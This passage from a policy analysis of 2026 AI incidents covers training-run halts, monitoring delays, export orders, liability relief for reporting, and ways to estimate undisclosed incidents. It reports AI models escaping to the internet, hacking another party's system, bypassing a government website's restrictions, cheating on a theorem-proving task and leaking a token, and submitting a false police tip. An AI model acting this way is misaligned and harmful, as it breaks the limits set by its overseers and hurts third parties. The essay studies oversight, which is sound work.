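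It also kept the decision to resume for itself, and planned to restart only after checking its fixes and trying to break them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Companies would then need approval to continue a run but not to stop one. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

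Outside review has been slower. The Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation and a lawsuit by an AI safety group. Either could produce consequences that METR can't impose, but probably long after OpenAI has replaced the models involved.

### Fast halts and slow detection

OpenAI has since tried to make halts faster. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page. Nine days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post on its safeguards. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and its monitors should end a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

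Such a system could have ended the September run much sooner. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a halt, the run would have ended about 19 minutes after the escape instead of nearly three hours.

It would have made no difference to the false police tip. Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police. In OpenAI's September case, about nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had a monitor on that run, whereas nobody seems to have recognised the Philadelphia form as a problem when the model submitted it.

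Detection was even slower in the case of the misuse by contractors. In April an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which confirmed that a few workers at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They had then used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

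But the access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. People misused the models, so this wasn't a control incident. Still, the access stayed open for hundreds of times as long as Anthropic took to close it. Halving the time to detection would have shortened the exposure by a week or more, compared with 45 minutes from halving the response time.

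Notification can also be slow. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian website for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Australian authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, but the authorities could not check this themselves soon after the incident.

The 35-second figure also comes from OpenAI and applies to jobs on systems it controls. Stopping a model doesn't withdraw a form it has already submitted. Another OpenAI model, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a code-sharing site. Halting that model quickly would have helped, but someone would still have had to cancel the token before a stranger used it.

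### The order against two Anthropic models

The US government's most forceful intervention of the year was the Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June. Anthropic's two most advanced models were then offline for 19 days, until 1 July. In August there was still no law designed for such halts, but members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which is how an export order could reach Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The order's terms suggest that the department worried more about who could use the models than about what the models might do by themselves. If so, the order was closer to a security measure than to a response to a control incident.

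The Commerce Department made the decision, and Anthropic had to comply, with poor options for getting it reviewed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the general law under which American courts review federal agencies. A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but a ruling might take longer than 19 days. Congress can ask questions, and the department can reconsider.

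Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, in effect a false alarm. Judging that claim requires knowing what danger the Commerce Department saw, what evidence it had, and whether the danger was real. The reversal doesn't settle the question, because the models would have come back whether Commerce had learned that there was never a danger or Anthropic had fixed a real one.

The order barred foreign nationals, but American users also lost service for 19 days. Even if the danger from foreign access was real, it had nothing to do with those users. A halt power written for AI incidents could avoid some of this disruption by letting an official restrict a single feature, group of users or type of deployment.

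Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's actions as a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw its models and had asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6.

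If that is right, companies need government approval but don't know the conditions for getting it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). This secrecy makes command harder to review and weakens it as a deterrent, because a company can't be sure of staying below a threshold it doesn't know.

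### From threats to relief

On 9 October, the Force responded to Anthropic's disclosure with a threatening statement. It said notification and repair were "not optional" for any AI company, but it isn't obvious what penalty the government could impose.

The administration has mostly relied on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have argued that existing law would work better than new rules, and President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. There are few precedents for who must pay when an AI agent causes harm.

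The threat also had an unfortunate target, because Anthropic had found the incidents itself and reported them to the government. The Force answered with a public rebuke, from which other companies could conclude that they should report sooner or look less hard for incidents. Police in Philadelphia had good reason to complain about the delay, but a regulator that wants more reports should make it clear that staying silent would have been worse for the company.

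In mid-November the Force changed course and urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, possibly longer, for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials reportedly said that existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. These details may be unreliable because Emergent sells software, relies here on an unnamed official, and places the meeting on both a Thursday and 14 November, which was a Saturday.

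If the account is right, the new policy fixes part of the problem. Hoefer cites research from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reports. Companies have less to fear from reporting an incident if agencies won't use the report against them. The policy also increases the advantage of reporting an incident over hiding it, as long as agencies punish companies that hide incidents.

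The relief is also only advice to agencies, each of which may apply it differently. Federal agencies can't cancel a state's penalties or stop a private plaintiff from suing, so a report could still be used as evidence in a case like the one against OpenAI over Hugging Face. Unlike pilots, who report to NASA, AI companies would apparently report to a process run by the same Force that threatened them a month earlier.

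There is no good evidence yet that either policy changed how much companies report. The timing counts against giving the October threat much credit for the earlier disclosures. OpenAI disclosed six incidents on 16 September and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It disclosed more later that month. Anthropic contacted the Force before the Force made its demand. Public attention after Hugging Face, or the companies' own searches of their records, may better explain the disclosures.

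Even a complete count of reports since November would be hard to interpret, because an increase could mean more candour, more incidents or better monitoring. The time from detection to notification, which was nine days for the false police tip, would be more informative. If it fell to a day or two across several companies, the policy would probably be part of the reason.

### Who checks the models for the government

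A commander or a shared body needs technical advice from someone who doesn't gain from a particular answer. In the United States, much of that work belongs to a small Commerce Department division that recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, AP via ABC News, 2026).

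Both former officials spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The concern is that the White House could soften a finding to suit the industry or the president, and that outsiders would have no way to tell, though nobody in the story claims that it has changed one. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had disappeared.

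A reasonable case for the arrangement is that staff who report to the White House might get more money and attention, and their warnings would reach top officials sooner in an emergency. The centre could use the help. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director in April lasted only days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also acting director.

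Reporting directly to the White House would make the centre faster but less independent. The government could keep much of the speed and limit the loss of independence by having the centre publish its findings, or at least send them to Congress at the same time as the White House. Congress or the public could then compare the centre's advice with the decision.

In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another party's system. It blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company. Anthropic's three break-ins also involved outside test environments. Outside testers may have fewer reasons to hide a bad result, but they can also make mistakes with dangerous systems, so a response body should investigate them too.

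### A shared decision about cryptography

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. In early December the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

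The companies answered on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

This case is one of the closest examples from 2026 of companies and government sharing a decision about a serious danger, though it doesn't count as an AI incident because the models didn't breach a limit or cause harm. The companies warned of the danger before anyone was hurt. The agency made a request, and the companies took some precautions without publicly accepting all of it.

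The case also shows how much such an arrangement depends on agreement. A request may not be enough if the NSA is right that the research should stop, but if the companies are right, an order would have halted useful work, since people can't repair weaknesses that nobody has studied. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a version of this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

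The NSA has a conflict of interest too. It protects American communications and also breaks foreign ones, so a weakness that endangers the public can be valuable to the agency. The companies have an interest in continuing their research. An outside group of cryptographers with access to the findings could weigh both claims, and its members would know which banks and software makers to warn first. Adding people would increase the risk of a leak, so the group would have to be small.

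Two competitors that act together may also face legal trouble. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for Anthropic's call to slow AI development had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit in September. A joint promise to restrict dangerous findings is easier to defend than one to slow development, but lawyers could still delay the next such promise.

### The incidents that nobody disclosed

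The table includes only incidents that someone detected and then disclosed. The companies with the most known incidents may have the worst controls, or they may search their records more thoroughly and publish more of what they find. A company with no disclosed incidents may be very safe, or it may not be looking for them.

Discoveries by outsiders show that companies' own lists of incidents are incomplete or at least disputed. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into the US Education Department's civil rights website. As of late September, OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, and the department had found no evidence that its website or databases were affected. If Transluce was right, the attempt could easily have stayed unknown, because it failed and left the department with nothing to report.

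Slow detection also makes recent months look safer than they were. If a company always took 72 days to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with the police tip, then on 5 December it would know of nothing that had happened after 24 September. If detection times varied, the recent incidents already on its list would be those it noticed unusually quickly, so its average time to detection would seem to improve even if nothing had changed. Researchers should therefore wait several months before comparing the autumn with the summer.

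False alarms are even harder to study. Companies publish accounts of models that escaped, but have little reason to report training runs they paused unnecessarily. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its monitors raise false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether its 30-minute rule is too cautious or not cautious enough. The government's record has the same gap, because officials who persuade a company to delay a model may never announce it.

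The evidence is also uneven across the three designs. A company's pause or a government's order leaves a dated record. If a threat persuades a company to cancel a reckless test, or a shared body prevents an incident by passing on a warning, there is no case to report. Case reports will therefore tend to show successful responses and failed prevention, whichever design works better overall.

A second search of the same records could help estimate how many incidents are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents in its logs and an outside reviewer, who hasn't seen the company's list, finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are still missing.

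METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts might make such a check possible at Anthropic, and other companies could offer similar access. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both used similar AI monitors, they would tend to miss the same incidents, and the estimate would be too low.
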